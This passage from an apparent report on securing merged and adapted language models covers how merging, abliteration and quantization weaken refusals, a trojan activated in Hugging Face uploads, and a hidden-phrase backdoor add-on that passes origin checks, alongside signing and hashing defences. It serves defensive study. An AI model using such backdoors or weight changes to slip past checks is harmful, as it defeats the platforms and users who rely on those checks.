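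The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may also be easier to jailbreak than models trained directly. It notes that nobody can test every possible input. Testing every combination of adapters is impractical too, since 1,000 adapters for one base model can form 499,500 pairs. A service can instead test each combination customers request, at the requested strengths, before serving it.

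Merging can weaken safeguards even when none of the parts is malicious. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes mixing the weights of two instruction-tuned models, one Gemma and one Qwen, with those of their base models. The merged models were less safe on a test of toxic text, scoring about the same as the base models, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base models are already public. That may be true for the public as a whole, but a service that had approved only the tuned model would be running a less safe one after the merge.

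*Audit Before You Merge*, by Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, found that some public adapters were made for a different version of the base model, with no warning to the user, and that others had updates close to zero. Two of the four adapters considered for a Mistral model failed a simple check for these faults. Adapters that passed could still interfere with each other. Merging four of them into a Llama model by the simplest method lowered its score by 10.5 percentage points on mathematics problems and 18.3 on programming. Although these results measure ability rather than safety, they show that testing adapters separately can be a poor way to predict how the merged model will perform.

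An adapter will load on any base model whose matrices have the right dimensions, including an abliterated version of the model it was tested on. A platform that measured refusals only on the original model would not know how often the abliterated one refuses with the adapter loaded.

Compression usually means quantization, which changes each weight slightly by storing it with fewer bits. The age detector from Africa and colleagues still worked on compressed adapters, but this does not show that a compressed language model refuses the same requests. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif cites research in which harmful changes to quantized models succeeded 88.7% of the time and still passed standard security checks. Sharif calls for separate signatures for the full and quantized weights.

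Files can also change after approval, as happened with the models on Hugging Face whose uploader later activated a hidden trojan. A platform that checked behavior only at the first upload would have approved the earlier version. Platforms need to repeat the relevant checks after every change, and should occasionally rescan old files when better detectors appear. Weight analysis takes little enough compute to make this practical.

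### Tying a verdict to exact files

A platform can record which files it approved by storing their hashes. Even a tiny change to a file gives it a new hash, which makes hashes unreliable for blocking banned files but useful for detecting changes to approved ones. If a file's hash doesn't match, nobody has reviewed that file, though it may be harmless.

Hashing only the weights file misses changes to the configuration file. The configuration file contains α, which sets the strength of the update, so changing α from 16 to 32 doubles the update without changing the weights file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists a hash for every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and puts one digital signature on the whole list. Anyone with the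 signer's public key can check that the list is genuine and that each file matches it.

The signature can also cover statements about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signed claims of the form "model X has property P", each tied to the identity of whoever made it. A hub could add its own claims to the uploader's. For an adapter, a useful claim would give the hashes of the adapter and base model, the strength, the type of compression, the test version and the date. A service could check all of this just before loading the model, when CoSAI recommends verifying signatures, and rerun the tests if anything had changed.

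Signing is already used to prove a model's origin. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub. The prototype signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, records the signature in a public log and shows visitors that the model is signed. Signed safety verdicts for adapters are still a proposal.

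Security researcher Bodhisattva Das (2026) showed that proof of origin is not enough by building a 136-kilobyte add-on for a Cisco security model. The add-on activates only on a hidden phrase and passes the usual origin checks. It is not a LoRA adapter, but a signature would not reveal a backdoor in one either. Das proposes combining signatures with a scan of the weights and an alert whenever a company loads a model that differs from the approved version, and also recommends monitoring the model's behavior.
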